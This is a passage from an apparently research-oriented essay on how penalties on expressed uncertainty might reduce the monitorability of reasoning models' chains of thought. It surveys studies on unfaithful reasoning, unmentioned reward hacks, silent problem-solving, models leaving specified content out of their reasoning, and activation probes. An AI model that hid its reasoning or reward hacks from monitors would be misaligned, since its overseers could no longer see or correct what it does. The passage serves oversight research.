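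Several of the risks they list apply to uncertainty penalties. A length penalty might cause a model to skip important steps. Direct supervision of the reasoning, such as rewarding a certain style, might make the text a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. A doubt penalty clearly supervises style. Entropy penalties and most confidence and stability rewards also score the reasoning itself, whereas majority voting compares only final answers. Pressure on the reasoning text can hide problems instead of solving them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety document describing a small Google training run in which the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

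Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so improved the model's behavior a lot and made it only slightly harder to monitor. The same could apply to a penalty on uncertainty that removed thousands of words of needless checking, since a reviewer with limited time might find the remaining text easier to use.

### What the text leaves out anyway

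Written reasoning is an incomplete record even without an uncertainty penalty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) and Korbak and colleagues both cite Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* on this point. Anwar and colleagues write that chains of thought can mislead by omitting things that influenced the answer, justifying a decision after the fact, or leaving out that the model exploited a flaw in its reward. In the planted-error tests by Yee and colleagues, models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

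Some reasoning also has little detectable effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues cut chains of thought at successive points, had the model continue from each cut, and measured how often it reached the original answer. They called a stretch of text consequential if adding it changed the probability of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95 percent certainty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 41.9 percent of chains from the open model GPT-OSS-120B contained a consequential stretch.

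The other chains may still have been useful, with many small steps each changing the probability by a few points, or the answer may have been settled as soon as the model processed the question. Readers of such a chain can't conclude from a lack of expressed doubt that the model was certain, or assume that any doubt they see affected the answer. The chain is already an incomplete record of the model's reasoning, and an uncertainty penalty would remove more of it.

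### Recent measurements of monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Uncertainty penalties often shorten the reasoning, so they could make a model harder to monitor even if the remaining text were just as honest.

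*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a later paper by OpenAI researchers (Pachocki et al., 2026), used two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The other is controllability, or how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. Some changes to the network's architecture and lower perplexity in the base model improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

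The result for reinforcement learning contrasts with an earlier one. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. No frontier model complied more than 15.4 percent of the time. In a small OLMo model trained on mathematics, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Both results can hold if the effect depends on the model and the kind of training. Low compliance wouldn't protect written doubt from an uncertainty penalty, because the penalty changes the model's parameters and doesn't rely on instructions.

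The finding about perplexity may not apply to uncertainty penalties. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, while policy entropy measures how uncertain it is about its own next token. Suppose two words are equally common at some point in human writing. A model that gives each a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of 2 there and an entropy of 1 bit. If training shifts the probabilities to 99 and 1 percent, entropy falls to 0.08 bits but perplexity rises to about 10. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, but this also does not show that lowering a model's entropy has the same effect.

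AISI reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion from its pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

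This weakens the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard problems. If a model can do the equivalent of 40 minutes of work silently, it may also be able to correct some mistakes silently, so that a reader sees only a clean solution. However, the test measured whether the model got the answer right, not how often it corrected itself.

Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. If this ability extends to expressions of doubt, an instruction to sound confident could remove many of them without further training. AISI tested only explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

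Neither study isolates the effect of uncertainty penalties. Pachocki and colleagues do not name these penalties among their factors, and AISI compared finished models that differ in size, architecture and training. The two studies do show that a model's reasoning can become hidden from readers for reasons unrelated to these penalties. They also cover some of the largest models in use, unlike most of the evidence on self-correction.

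### What compression removes

The experiment by Anwar and colleagues is more relevant to uncertainty penalties because it changed the training of a single model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty that depended on whether the answer was correct. A language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a chain rated 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage scores √(4 × 3), or about 3.46.

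Monitorability fell on all three benchmarks. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model further to make its reasoning more informative, which recovered some of the loss while keeping most of the reduction in length:

| Benchmark | Score before compression | Score after compression | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
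| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |

The losses were small compared with the change in length. On GPQA-Diamond, the average chain shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by 8 percent. The share of chains with a consequential stretch fell from 41.9 to 37.4 percent, then returned to 41.9 percent after the further training. The margins of error are about 7 points either way, so chance could explain both changes.

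Uncertainty penalties often shorten reasoning too, so they may well cause similar losses. But the score doesn't measure expressed doubt, so a model could stop expressing it altogether and keep a perfect score, as long as its text contained all the steps that led to its answer. For example, a solution to the box problem that confidently minimizes the diagonal and shows every step could get full marks for coverage and legibility.

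The training that restored monitorability might even discourage some kinds of doubt. It rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable. For each question x, the model writes n chains z with outputs o, and the reward for pair i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Take four chains and an output of one token. If the output has a probability of 90 percent after its own chain and 10 percent after each of the others, the average is 30 percent and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. If the chain ends with two answers still open, so that the output has a probability of only 50 percent, the reward falls to 0.92.

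The formula thus favors a chain that settles on an answer, whether right or wrong. Doubt lowers the reward only if it remains unresolved at the end of the chain, and this is the doubt a reviewer might most want to see. The effect may be small in practice because Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for chains that are already informative and limit how far the model's outputs can change for a given chain, but they did not measure expressions of doubt.

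*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three other kinds of further training that generally improved measured monitorability, by varying amounts. One was self-distillation on the model's own answers, the same general technique that removed doubt when the teacher could see the solution. Whether the reasoning becomes easier or harder to monitor therefore probably depends more on what the teacher sees and which answers the developers select than on the technique itself.

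### Uncertainty inside the model

When a model stops expressing doubt in its text, that doubt may still be detectable in its token probabilities or internal activations. After Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its token-based confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. A program with access to the probabilities could find errors that a user would miss by asking the model how sure it was. But entropy penalties and most confidence rewards act on these same probabilities, and if training made the model equally certain of right and wrong answers, the probabilities would no longer help find errors.

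Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that predicts some property from a model's activations. Anwar and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of harmful requests. At various points in the reasoning, the probe had to predict whether the model's response would be unsafe, and two language models made the same prediction from the text. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe responses, before and after training to make the reasoning more informative. Guessing would score 50 percent:

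| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano, from the text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from the text | Probe, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5 → 70.2% | 63.8 → 74.6% | 71.4 → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1 → 67.4% | 68.1 → 73.4% | 74.1 → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3 → 66.1% | 64.5 → 69.8% | 68.5 → 73.6% |

The probe did better than both readers in every comparison, so the activations probably contained information that was hard to get from the text. Part of its advantage may come from training on labeled examples of this task. The probe also improved when the text became more informative, which suggests there is no simple tradeoff between how much the text reveals and how much the activations reveal.

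These probes predicted unsafe responses, not mistakes or doubt. To test whether a model still represents doubt after training with an uncertainty penalty, researchers would need to fit one probe to predict wrong answers before that training and a new one afterward, and have a reader make the same predictions from the text alone. If the reader's predictions got worse after training and the probe's didn't, the model would still contain information that its text no longer showed. The comparison should use different answers to the same problem, because otherwise a probe could succeed by recognizing which problems are hard.

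A doubt penalty targets particular words and might leave the underlying activations largely intact, but StaRPO computes its stability reward from the activations, so it could alter the signal a probe relies on. Even a reliable probe would mainly help developers, because people who use a closed model can see its text but not its activations.
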